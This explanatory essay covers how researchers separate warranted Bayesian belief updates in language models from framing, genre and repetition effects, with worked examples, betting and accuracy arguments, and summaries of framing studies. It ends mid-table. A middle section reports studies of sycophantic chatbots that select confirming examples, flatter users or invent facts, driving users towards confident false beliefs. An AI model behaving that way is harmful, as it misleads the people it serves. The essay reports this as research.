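# How to tell evidence-based belief change from framing effects in AI reasoners

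## Belief, evidence, framing, genre and repetition

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give a probability for almost any claim if asked, and that probability often changes when more text is added to the conversation. The new text may contain evidence, or it may only reword the same content, present it in another kind of document, or repeat it. Researchers who study belief change in these models want to know which of these changed the answer, and whether it should have.

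A model might give a credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 0.30 to the claim that a new sleeping drug works better than a placebo. After reading a report of a small trial in which the drug did better, it might answer the same question with 0.75. The two numbers alone do not show whether the change was reasonable. An observer would first need some assurance that both numbers measure the same thing. The observer would then need to know how strongly such a report favours the claim, whether the model had already counted the trial towards its 0.30, whether a duller write-up of the same trial would have had the same effect, and how much the answer varies when the question is repeated.

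### Three ways to read off a belief

An elicited belief is the probability or answer a model gives when asked a question, with no assumption about what produced it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for distinguishing deference to users from rational updating, takes this usage from behavioural economics and calls the numbers "behavioral commitments". Whether they are beliefs in any fuller sense is a separate dispute.

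The simplest way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim is to ask it for a percentage. A second method uses token probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An experimenter can read the probabilities of "true" and "false" at the point where the answer would begin, then rescale the pair to sum to one. The third method is repeated sampling, in which the experimenter asks the same question several times with some randomness switched on and records the fraction of "true" answers, so seven out of ten gives 0.7.

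These methods can disagree badly. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, tried all three on 23 open models, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. They checked calibration, which is good when answers given 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time. Token probabilities were best calibrated, followed by agreement over ten samples and then stated percentages. The stated percentages clustered at multiples of five, and some fell below 25% on questions with four options, even though the most likely of four options must have a probability of at least 25%. Stated confidence can also be too high. On a hard ten-option test, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same items.

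Token probabilities depend on all the text before the answer, which is an important weakness here. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answers fixed and varied only the preceding text. The answers had a mean token probability of .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt under which the model had originally produced them. An experimenter who puts a trial report before a question also changes the preceding text, so some of the change in token probability may have nothing to do with the trial. Free-form answers add another problem, because the probability of a particular string partly reflects how natural its phrasing is. Terranova and colleagues found that token probabilities lost their calibration advantage on such answers.

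Repeated sampling fails in a different way, because it can overstate a model's confidence. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*) told GPT-4o to pick A with probability 0.70 and B with probability 0.30. It picked A in all 200 calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. The task involved random draws, not beliefs, but the same problem applies to beliefs. If a model holds a claim 70% likely and gives its best answer every time, it will answer "true" ten times out of ten, and sampling will put its confidence at 1.0. The choice of method can also change the apparent size of a difference between beliefs. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) compares two ways of implanting a belief in a model. On one model, switching from token probabilities to sampling widened the measured gap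 by 8.8 percentage points for one technique and 19.4 for the other.

For the strongest models, there is a decent case for simply asking for a probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 prompts about the same case, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for probabilities and others for decisions. From the answers they inferred a single hidden number per case, then checked how well it predicted answers they had held back. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive value of the number inferred from all the other responses, but in weak models it had much less.

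This is compatible with the poor results for stated percentages in the multilingual study. Terranova and colleagues compared confidence with the truth, in models of at most 32 billion parameters, while Smolin and Wilder compared it with what the model did next. A stated probability can be too high and still track the model's own behaviour, and that tracking probably matters more for studying change. The before and after readings have to come from the same method and the same question. The rest of the drug example assumes that they do, and that both are stated percentages.

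### How far the report should move the model

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that many philosophers and statisticians also take as the standard for rational learning, turns the question into arithmetic. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability of a claim divided by the probability that it is false. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule:

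odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a small trial of a working drug produces a report like this one 60% of the time, and a small trial of a useless drug does so 20% of the time, through luck or loose methods. The likelihood ratio is then 3. The model started at a probability of 0.30, which is odds of 3/7. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 9/7, which is a probability of 9/16, or about 0.56.

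With a likelihood ratio of 3, the report supports a move from 0.30 to 0.56. A move to 0.75, or odds of 3, would take a likelihood ratio of 7, so the difference needs another explanation. The model may have had good reason to consider the trial stronger evidence than the observer did. It may also have ignored its prior of 0.30 and started from even odds, in which case a likelihood ratio of 3 leads to exactly 0.75. Psychologists call this error base-rate neglect when people make it. Or something in the report other than the trial result may have raised the model's estimate.

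The same step becomes addition in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p). The statistician I. J. Good states the rule in *Weight of Evidence* as "initial log-odds plus weight of evidence = final log-odds", where the weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio of 3 has a weight of 1.10 in natural logarithms.

| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.30 | 3/7 | −0.85 |
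| After it, by Bayes' rule | 0.56 | 9/7 | +0.25 |
| After it, as the model answered | 0.75 | 3 | +1.10 |

The model moved by 1.95 where the evidence was worth 1.10, leaving 0.85 unexplained. Good's paper also shows why raw differences in probability are a poor measure of evidence. Rises from 1/2 to 3/4 and from 3/4 to 1 both add a quarter, but the second ends in certainty, which is infinitely far away on the log-odds scale. The scale dates back to wartime codebreaking, where Alan Turing named its unit the ban. Good estimates that the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive is about a deciban, a tenth of a ban. The unexplained part of the model's move is 3.7 decibans, too large to be a rounding error.

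Addition also makes the effect of more evidence easy to calculate. A second independent, equally strong trial would add another 1.10 and raise the credence to 0.79. A model that read one report twice and mistakenly counted it as two would also reach 0.79.

A warranted update is a change of credence in the direction and by the amount that the available evidence supports. Drift is a change in elicited belief that the evidence received does not warrant. The rise from 0.56 to 0.75 is drift if nothing else accounts for it, even though the model had reason to raise its credence. A model that stayed at 0.30 would also have erred, by ignoring the trial.

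### Frame, genre and repetition

A frame is one of several ways of presenting the same facts or question. The trial report might say that 70 of 100 patients slept better, or that 30 of 100 did not. A reader can work out either sentence from the other.

Genre is the kind of text in which a claim appears: a journal article, a news story, a poem. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models true articles from a single collection and counted how often each model called them fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 called celebrity stories fake more often than hard news, by 10.1 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 did so by 8.8. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable gap. Rewriting the celebrity stories in a sober news style made little consistent difference, so tone alone does not seem to explain the gap. Subject matter may explain it, because celebrity stories also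 make different claims from political ones, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of genre.

Repetition means that the same claim appears again without new evidence. People tend to rate repeated statements as truer than new ones, a finding from 1977 that psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) tested four models for this effect. They showed each model five short social media feeds that all contained the same statement, then asked it to rate that statement and three it had not seen. Gemma-3-4b rated the repeated statements as truer, but GPT-5-nano did not.

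All three differ from the general instability of language models, whose answers can change after almost any edit to a prompt. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) distinguishes framing effects, which push answers in a particular direction, from general sensitivity to prompts, which only makes answers inconsistent. The difference shows up over many questions. In *FramingQA* (2026), models got 55 to 62% of neutrally worded questions right. When the wording leaned towards the correct answer, they got 70 to 90% right, and when it leaned towards a wrong one, most fell below their neutral score.

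A single changed answer cannot reveal the direction of an effect, and even many changed answers can mislead, because a model may also change its answers when a question is merely paraphrased. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased a sentence, 14.1% of the answers changed, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. The same approach can still detect real effects. In a test of guessing people's occupations from short biographies, it clearly showed a small gender effect with a consistent direction. *Framing Matters* (2026) also uses paraphrases as a control. Stories told in value-laden terms changed decisions about 21 percentage points more often than paraphrases did, while vivid storytelling changed them no more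 often than paraphrases did.

For the drug case, this means rerunning the question with several neutral rewordings of the report. If the answers scatter between 0.45 and 0.80, a single answer of 0.75 is not very informative. If they cluster near 0.56 and only the enthusiastic original gives 0.75, the wording probably explains the difference. However, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that if two wordings can legitimately mean different things, different answers to them are not a sign of failure.

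### Why the right answer does not settle the matter

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, discuss in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer in light of text in its prompt or conversation, without retraining. They argue that whether an update is warranted depends on the support available at the time, not on whether the answer turns out to be right. Credible evidence sometimes points to the wrong answer, and an unsupported assertion sometimes happens to be true. If a large trial later showed that the drug works, the model's 0.75 would turn out to be closer to the truth than 0.56, but calling the bigger move better for that reason would judge the model by information it could not have used.

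Outcomes are a fair test of a model's habits over many cases but a poor test of any one update. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, note that a model which jumps to one hypothesis after a single experiment may happen to be right and beat an ideal Bayesian on that run, but over many runs it will sometimes rule out the truth, and on average it will do worse. In the drug example, among many claims that start at a well-founded 0.30 and then gain a report with a likelihood ratio of 3, nine in sixteen (about 0.56) are true. We can score each credence by its squared distance from the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. On the true claims, 0.75 scores much better than 0.56. Over all the claims, though, a model that always answers 0.75 averages 0.28, while one that always answers 0.56 averages 0.25. Moral and cultural questions, which Atwell and colleagues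 include in their tests, may have no agreed outcome to check.

Researchers and philosophers use four different standards to judge what credence the available support warrants. Bayes' rule requires the new odds to equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which here gives a credence of 0.56. Invariance under rewording requires the same credence from any two descriptions that carry the same information, such as "70 patients slept better" and "30 did not". Those who treat wording as evidence reply that a writer's choice of words, source and genre can be informative about the drug, so a credence may rightly change with it. Under the causal standard, the trial result must have produced the change. If it did, deleting only that result from the report should move the model's credence back towards 0.30.

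## The view that Bayes' rule sets the standard

On the Bayesian view, a change of credence is legitimate when it equals the result of conditioning on what the reasoner learned. To condition on some evidence is to take the old credence in a claim, given that evidence, and adopt it as the new credence in the claim. With c for the old credences, c′ for the new ones, X for the claim and E for everything learned:

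c′(X) = c(X | E) = c(X and E) / c(E)

Suppose the model in the sleeping-drug example accepts the likelihoods used there. Its credence that the drug works and a favourable report appears is 0.30 × 0.6, or 0.18. Its credence that the drug is useless and such a report appears is 0.70 × 0.2, or 0.14. c(E) is the sum of these, 0.32, so the new credence that the drug works is 0.18/0.32, or 0.5625, which matches the answer from the odds.

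This rule is demanding because the old credences must already account for everything that affects the size of the change. Eloquence or a pleasant tone may move the reasoner only if it already regarded them as evidence.

Philosophers call the rule conditionalization. In *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, Pettigrew (2019) distinguishes versions of the rule that concern a reasoner's actual changes in belief, its plans, and its dispositions. The dispositional version suits language models best, because a trained model has settled tendencies to respond to a text whether or not it has anything that counts as a plan. This version also suits the arguments for the rule, which apply to a whole policy for handling whatever evidence might arrive.

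### The betting argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to someone who considers each one fair. The Dutch book argument assumes that a reasoner with a credence of 0.30 in a claim will buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The philosophers David Lewis and Paul Teller applied the argument to bets made at different times. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) gives their construction in general form, and the drug example can supply the numbers.

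Suppose the model is disposed to answer 0.75 after a favourable report, where conditioning gives 0.5625. A bookmaker who knows this proposes three trades.

1. Before any report, the model sells the bookmaker a ticket for $56.25 that pays $100 if the drug works. The sale is void if no favourable report appears.
2. At the same time, the model pays $6 for a ticket that pays $18.75 if a favourable report appears. Its credence in that is 0.32, so the price is fair.
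3. If the report does appear, the model pays $75 for a ticket that pays $100 if the drug works. At a credence of 0.75, that price is fair too.

| | First trade | Second trade | Third trade | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No favourable report | void | −$6.00 | none | −$6.00 |
| Favourable report, drug works | −$43.75 | +$12.75 | +$25.00 | −$6.00 |
| Favourable report, drug useless | +$56.25 | +$12.75 | −$75.00 | −$6.00 |

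The model loses $6 whatever happens. It sells a ticket for $56.25 and buys the same ticket back for $75, and the second trade spreads that loss so that the model also loses if no report comes. If the model tended to move too little, the bookmaker would take the other side of each trade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* works through a similar case with a sure loss of two cents. No such series of trades exists against a reasoner who always conditions.

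Language models rarely bet, but the bets only illustrate the fault, which is that the model gives two prices for the same ticket. A more serious limit is that the argument applies only to policies for changing beliefs. A bookmaker cannot exploit a single move to 0.75 unless he knew in advance that it would happen.

The argument also assumes that each piece of evidence leads to exactly one new credence. Pettigrew describes a meteorologist who assigns a 60% probability to a hurricane having hit Panama City, 20% to Pensacola, and the rest to two towns outside Florida. If she learns that it hit Florida, she should move to 75% for Panama City and 25% for Pensacola. Suppose her rule instead lets her adopt either 70/30 or 80/20, and gives her the same leeway if the hurricane hit outside Florida. She never adopts the credences that Bayes' rule requires, but no bookmaker can exploit her. This exception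 matters for language models because their answers often vary from run to run.

Some philosophers reject the argument altogether. Gallow holds that Dutch book arguments across time are invalid. In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen stopped relying on them because they depend on a theory of decision that may be too simple.

### The accuracy argument

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, judge update rules by accuracy (closeness to the truth) rather than money. They prove that, under certain conditions, conditionalization is the only rule that maximizes expected accuracy, as calculated from the reasoner's old credences.

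The drug example shows why. Before the report, the model can ask which answer it should give if a favourable one appears. By its own credences, the drug works in 56.25% of the cases in which that happens. With squared distance as the penalty again, the expected penalty for an answer x is

0.5625 × (1 − x)² + 0.4375 × x² = 0.246 + (x − 0.5625)²

The 0.246 is fixed, and the other term is zero only when x is 0.5625. Answering 0.75 adds 0.035. The same reasoning applies to every other piece of evidence that might arrive, so the best complete policy is to condition on whichever one arrives.

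Greaves and Wallace's result requires the penalty for inaccuracy to be strictly proper, meaning that a reasoner with a given credence expects that credence, and no other, to score best. Squared distance from the truth meets this condition, but plain distance doesn't, because a reasoner at 0.5625 would minimize its expected distance by answering 1. Someone could reject the argument by rejecting strict propriety, but a measure that favors claiming certainty when one is only 56% confident seems a poor measure of accuracy.

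This argument also applies to the meteorologist. Adopting either 70% or 80% adds 0.0025 to her expected penalty for Panama City, provided that which one she adopts carries no information about the hurricane. So random scatter in a model's answers lowers their expected accuracy even where no bookmaker can profit from it.

### Why a predictable change signals an error

If no favourable report appears, which has a probability of 0.68, conditioning takes the model down to 0.12/0.68, or about 0.18. If one does appear, the model rises to 0.5625. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives 0.12 + 0.18, or 0.30, the credence it started with. This is no accident of the numbers. Summing over every piece of evidence that might arrive,

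Σ c(E) × c(X | E) = Σ c(X and E) = c(X)

Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected future value equals its present value, so this is the martingale property of credences. It does not require rises and falls to be equally likely. Here a fall is about twice as likely as a rise, but the rise is about twice as big.

A model disposed to answer 0.75 breaks the property. Its expected future credence is 0.32 × 0.75 + 0.12, or 0.36. This exceeds 0.30 by 0.06, which on a $100 ticket is the $6 that the bookmaker collected. If a reasoner can foresee that its credence will rise on average, either it already has the reason for the rise and should count it now, or there is no such reason. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests language models for this by checking whether an observer can predict the direction of their updates from the starting credence alone.

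Van Fraassen describes a weather forecaster who announces in the evening that the chance of rain is 50%, although his own procedures guarantee that his figure will be below 20% by morning, whatever data arrive overnight. Viewers should not treat the evening figure as his best estimate. Van Fraassen proposes a general principle called Reflection, which says that a person's credence in a claim, on the supposition that she will later have credence x in it, should be x. It follows that her present credence should equal her expected future credence. He argues that anyone who conditions satisfies Reflection automatically. Briggs adds that she must also be certain that she will condition and that what she conditions on will be true.

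Briggs discusses a case that shows why the proviso matters. Persi, a magician, is about to report how a fair coin landed. A listener is 90% certain that he knows the result, but she also knows that he is eloquent enough to convince her completely either way. Reflection requires her credence in heads to be 1 on the supposition that Persi will convince her of heads. Briggs's corrected principle gives 0.95, which is 0.90 for the chance that he knows plus half of the remaining 0.10 for the chance that he guesses correctly. The 0.05 difference is the part of the expected change that comes from his eloquence.

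A predictable change in credence signals an error, but the error may lie in the coming update rather than in the present credence. Maher (1992) similarly argues in *Diachronic Rationality* that Reflection is not a general requirement of rationality, but that under suitable conditions it is irrational to go through with a shift that violates it. If an experimenter can predict that a certain style of writing will raise a model's credence whatever the content, it is natural to conclude that the higher credence is wrong and that the model has no obligation to start there.

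If an experimenter shows a model only favourable reports, its credence should rise every time. This does not violate the martingale property, which concerns the average over all the evidence the model thought it might see, weighted by how likely it thought each piece was.

### The coherent but gullible reasoner

The main objection to the Bayesian standard starts from the fact that the betting and accuracy arguments both take the reasoner's old credences, including its likelihoods, for granted.

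A second model might also believe that writers use confident prose for 70% of working drugs and 30% of useless ones, whatever the trial found. For this model, a confident and favourable report has a likelihood ratio of 3 × 7/3, or 7, which raises the probability that the drug works from 0.30 to 0.75. The rise from 0.56 to 0.75, which looked like drift in the first model, therefore follows from Bayes' rule in the second. No bookmaker can exploit this model, and by its own estimate it is as accurate as it can be. But if writers are in fact just as confident about useless drugs, the model is wrong to treat confident prose as evidence, even though it can still pass every test of coherence.

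To be coherent, a model that counts confident prose in favour of the drug must count dull prose against it, so a dull but favourable report should leave this model at 0.36. A model that goes to 0.75 for confident prose and stays at 0.56 for dull prose has no consistent set of likelihoods. An experimenter can check for this inconsistency.

*Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (Molavi 2021) proves that coherence rules out very little when nobody knows what the reasoner believes about its sources. In one example, a person starts with a credence of 0.5 in a claim. Her credence moves to 0.8 a quarter of the time and to 1 otherwise. Because it always rises, it appears to violate the martingale property. But Bayes' rule permits this if she had assigned a 44% probability to a third kind of evidence, which would have refuted the claim but never actually occurs. With a finite set of possibilities, almost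 the only change an observer can call non-Bayesian is a rise from a credence of zero. A group may therefore fail a martingale test because its members ignore Bayes' rule, or because they follow it with false beliefs about where their evidence comes from.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study a realistic way that people could come to hold such false beliefs. A user tells a chatbot her hypothesis, and the chatbot replies with examples generated as if the hypothesis were true. This is a form of sycophancy, which means deferring to a user's view more than it warrants as evidence. The user mistakes the examples for a fair sample of the world, but she conditions on each one correctly.

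The analysis shows that over a long conversation, the user's credence concentrates on whichever hypothesis she stated. But averaged over the hypotheses she might have stated, her expected credence in each one does not change. If users give a false hypothesis a credence of 0.7 and state hypotheses at random in proportion to their credences, about 70% of them will state the false one and end up nearly certain of it. The martingale property holds exactly even though nobody has learned anything, so passing a martingale test is weak evidence that a reasoner is learning.

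Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people, who had to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers. The rule was that all three must be even, and everyone began with 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, the chatbot, GPT-5.1, gave them another sequence.

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Mean change in confidence |
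|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instruction on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

Among participants who used a fifth version, which was instructed to flatter them, 11.8% found the rule. The chatbot that fitted its sequences to the participant's rule was also instructed to make them follow the true rule, so it could mislead people without telling them anything false.

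The gap between the random sequences and the chatbot's default behaviour is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in discovery between the confirming and the contradicting chatbot could be due to chance (p = .143). The confidence figures are harder to interpret, because participants rated whichever rule they held at the time, and some had changed rules in between. The study shows that people ended up roughly where a misled Bayesian would, in a short task with nothing at stake, but it did not measure whether they updated by the right amounts.

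*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated longer conversations. Its Bayesian users started at even odds and assumed the chatbot was impartial. When the chatbot always chose its reply to please the user and could invent facts, half of the users became at least 99% confident of a falsehood within 100 rounds. Restricting the chatbot to true facts lowered that rate, but not to the level of an impartial chatbot. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also reduced the danger but did not remove it.

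Defenders of Bayes' rule can exclude the gullible reasoner by adding one of two requirements to coherence. The first is that likelihoods match real frequencies, which would make the second model's figures of 70% and 30% mistakes. Molavi shows that this requirement restores the martingale test, because if a reasoner's beliefs about its evidence are true, changes in its credences must average to zero in the world as well as in its own expectations. A general theorem about martingales also implies that a reasoner who starts at even odds with correct likelihoods has at most a 1 in 99 chance of reaching 99% confidence in a given false claim, however long the conversation lasts.

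The drawback is that warrant then depends on facts the reasoner may not have. A model might have learned from text in which confident prose was more likely to be true, then encounter a source in which it is not. It is also unclear whether the relevant frequency is that of all drug trials, of small ones, or of small ones paid for by the manufacturer. Betting arguments do not help much. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) notes that there is one for deferring to objective chances, but a reasoner who is mistaken about the chances can still defer to what it believes they are.

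The other way is to hold that any body of evidence fixes a single rational credence. A reasoner with no evidence that confident prose is more likely to be true would then be irrational to rely on that confidence, even if its credences were coherent. This departs from the permissive Bayesianism that Pettigrew describes, which allows a wide range of starting credences and restricts only how they change. The single rational credence is hard to find, however. Two competent statisticians might disagree about whether the drug report deserves a likelihood ratio of 3 or 5, and no agreed method would settle the disagreement.

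The first reply is more useful for testing models. An experimenter can build a task where she sets the likelihoods and tells the model what they are. Where she cannot, Molavi's analysis suggests also asking the model for its beliefs about the evidence, such as how often useless drugs get reports like this one. Comparing the update with those answers shows whether the model is consistent. Checking whether the answers are true requires separate data.

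### Learning from an argument

Suppose the first model reached 0.75 because it left out its starting credence of 0.30. A user shows it the correct arithmetic, and it lowers its credence to 0.56. The change is plainly an improvement, even though the user gave it no new evidence about the drug.

Bayes' rule has trouble describing how a reasoner learns from a valid argument. The laws of probability assign 1 to every logical truth, so a coherent reasoner is already certain of everything that follows from what it knows, and it can learn nothing from a valid argument. Philosophers call this idealization logical omniscience. No person or machine comes close to it, but the betting argument still requires it, because someone with a credence of 0.9 in a theorem will sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that is certain to pay a dollar. Some authors set the problem aside. Spohn (2023), for example, restricts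 his treatment of Reflection to empirical matters and regards the formal sciences as a very different topic.

In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed a repair that treats "this theory implies that observation" as a claim in which a reasoner can have a credence between 0 and 1. Discovering the implication then counts as ordinary evidence. For example, astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein showed in 1915 that general relativity accounts for it. On Garber's account, the new evidence was that the theory implied the anomaly. In the same way, the model can condition on the discovery that its figures imply 0.56. The repair is only partial, because Garber's reasoner still immediately sees every consequence that depends on "and", "or" and "not" alone. The proposal also gives no rule for how strongly the reasoner should expect a given implication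 before checking it.

Logical induction goes further by weakening the betting test. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats each mathematical sentence as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's credence in a sentence is the price at which it will buy or sell the share, and prices change from day to day as the reasoner works things out. Very roughly, a reasoner meets the standard if no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a finite amount. A reasoner may therefore be unsure of a theorem for a time without counting as irrational. *Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that meets the standard and shows that it learns to predict patterns of truth among mathematical statements, often long before it could check the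 statements one by one.

The standard is still of little use for judging a single change of mind. It forbids unlimited profits but permits any finite run of bad prices, so a model could overreact to a hundred arguments without violating it. It does establish that changing a credence by thinking can be part of a rational policy.

In practice, an observer has to look at the argument itself. If it is valid and the model already accepted its premises, the model has good reason to follow it. If an invalid argument in the same style would have moved the model just as far, the model's response looks more like the listener's response to Persi. A one-sided selection of valid arguments raises the problem that Batista and Griffiths found with examples, because each argument is sound but someone chose it for the side it supports.

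Limited reasoners can also miss very short inferences. A logically omniscient Bayesian must respond identically to "seventy of 100 patients slept better" and "thirty of 100 did not" because they are the same evidence, but a language model first has to work out that they are equivalent.

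## The view that equivalent wordings must produce equal beliefs

The invariance principle requires equivalent descriptions, such as "70 of 100 patients slept better" and "30 of 100 did not", to produce the same credence. It does not specify what that credence should be, so an experimenter can test it easily with two equivalent wordings and no agreed prior or likelihood ratio.

The best-known statement of this principle, called invariance, concerns choices rather than beliefs. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) ranks four assumptions of the standard theory of rational choice by how hard each is to give up. The weakest is cancellation, under which a chooser should ignore any state of the world in which the options turn out the same. Many theorists have abandoned it. Some have also given up transitivity, under which anyone who prefers A to B and B to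 C must prefer A to C. Dominance, under which a chooser should take an option that is better in some state and never worse, is harder to reject. Invariance ranks highest, as the only assumption every theorist accepted.

Tversky and Kahneman add that theorists rarely state invariance as an axiom because it is "tacitly assumed" in how they describe the options. Theorists who represent a gamble as a list of payoffs and probabilities leave out its wording before any reasoning starts. Defenders of invariance consider wording as irrelevant as typeface.

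Someone who does want an argument can adapt the ones for Bayes' rule. Suppose the model answers 0.75 after one wording and 0.56 after the other. A bookmaker can buy a $100 ticket on the drug from it for $56 under the second wording and sell the ticket back for $75 under the first. The model loses $19 whether or not the drug works. It also loses accuracy. For any two answers a and b with average m, and a truth value t of 1 or 0,

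½(a − t)² + ½(b − t)² = (m − t)² + ¼(a − b)²

If the penalty is the squared distance between the answer and the truth, a model that answers 0.75 half the time and 0.56 the other half has an average penalty 0.009 higher than one that always answers 0.655, whether or not the drug works. This assumes that each wording is equally common for working and useless drugs. Critics of invariance reply that in practice a writer's choice of frame often reveals something about the facts.

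Tversky and Kahneman apply the principle to ordinary reasoners as well as ideal ones. They hold that if someone would recognize on reflection that two descriptions present the same problem, she should make the same choice under both, even without reflecting.

### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine an outbreak expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programs to fight it. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

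| Group | Certain program | Risky program | Chose certain | Chose risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 152 students | "200 people will be saved" | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% | 28% |
| 155 students | "400 people will die" | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% | 78% |

Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so the two certain programs are the same, and so are the two risky ones. Yet most students in the first group preferred the certain program, and most in the second preferred the gamble.

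Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life gained or lost adds less than the one before. As a rough illustration, let the value of a number of lives be its square root. Saving 200 people is then worth 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 8.2, so certainty wins. In terms of deaths, the certain program scores −20 and the gamble −16.3, so the gamble wins. (The full theory also gives probabilities unequal weight.)

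*A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that hundreds of studies have found this result, and that in meta-analyses, changes to the task altered the size of the effect but did not remove it. In the original study, though, about a quarter of the participants in each group chose against the pattern.

It has been harder to settle whether the two versions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400. A reader might take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved, which would make the certain program better than the gamble on average. Reading "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die" would make the certain program worse. In most earlier studies that spelled out what happens to everyone, the framing effect disappeared.

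DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this with 1,697 American adults and scenarios about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. He varied whether each option's description gave its good side, its bad side or both. The framing effect persisted even when both options were fully described. An earlier experiment by DeKay and Dou had a similar result, but only 97 of its participants saw fully described options, whereas the new one aimed for 240 in each frame. In the earlier experiment, the effect ranged from amplified to reversed depending on what the descriptions left out. Incomplete descriptions therefore strongly influence the effect, but they do not seem to explain all of it.

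### Which framing effects concern belief

Switching programs in the disease problem is not evidence of a change in belief. Two students could agree exactly on how many people would die under each program and still choose differently because they value the outcomes differently. Likewise, a language model could switch programs when the wording changes because it values the outcomes differently, while still expecting the same number of deaths under each.

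The disease problem is an example of what psychologists call risky-choice framing. The two descriptions of the drug trial are an example of attribute framing, which describes a single property in different ways, as when a shop labels the same beef 80% lean or 20% fat. An attribute frame tests belief if the question that follows is "How likely is it that the drug works?" The answer to "Would you take the drug?" also depends on how much the person fears side effects.

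Tversky and Kahneman's medical example uses the second kind of question. Some respondents read how many of 100 patients survive surgery or radiation therapy for lung cancer, and others read how many die. In the first group, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% in the second. Both descriptions are complete, because 90 survivors out of 100 means ten deaths. The effect was as large among experienced physicians as among clinic patients, so ignorance of medicine does not explain it. However, the respondents were choosing a treatment rather than estimating a probability.

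Much other research on framing uses frames that emphasize different considerations, so it does not test invariance. Kühberger cites the example of government aid to the poor, which a politician can present as a humanitarian act or as a spending problem. A person can reasonably respond differently to these two frames. Kühberger also cites a count of 380 framing papers published between 1997 and 2007, in which about 60% used frames of this sort and only about 20% used equivalent ones.

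Loaded questions bear more directly on belief. "This is fraud, isn't it?" and "Is this fraud?" are about the same fact, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. But a loaded question usually contains something the neutral one lacks, such as a hint about what the asker thinks.

### Questions that suggest an answer

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, built the largest of these tests from 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and household robotics. In one legal case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local store has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. Legal experts classed this as a question about courts rather than consumer rights. The researchers asked nine open models about each of the 594 legal, financial and medical cases in dozens of ways. Some versions named the right category or a wrong one, while others added a premise that pointed towards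 one of them or turned the question into a negative. The researchers ran the robotics cases separately, giving GPT-4.1 mini seven versions of each instruction.

The earlier averages for this benchmark mix questions with and without added premises. The cleanest comparison uses multiple-choice questions that name one option without adding a premise, such as "Is this a consumer question?"

| Model | Accuracy when the question named the right option | When it named a wrong option | Gap |
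|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60.2 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 81.6% | 47.7% | 33.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50.1 |
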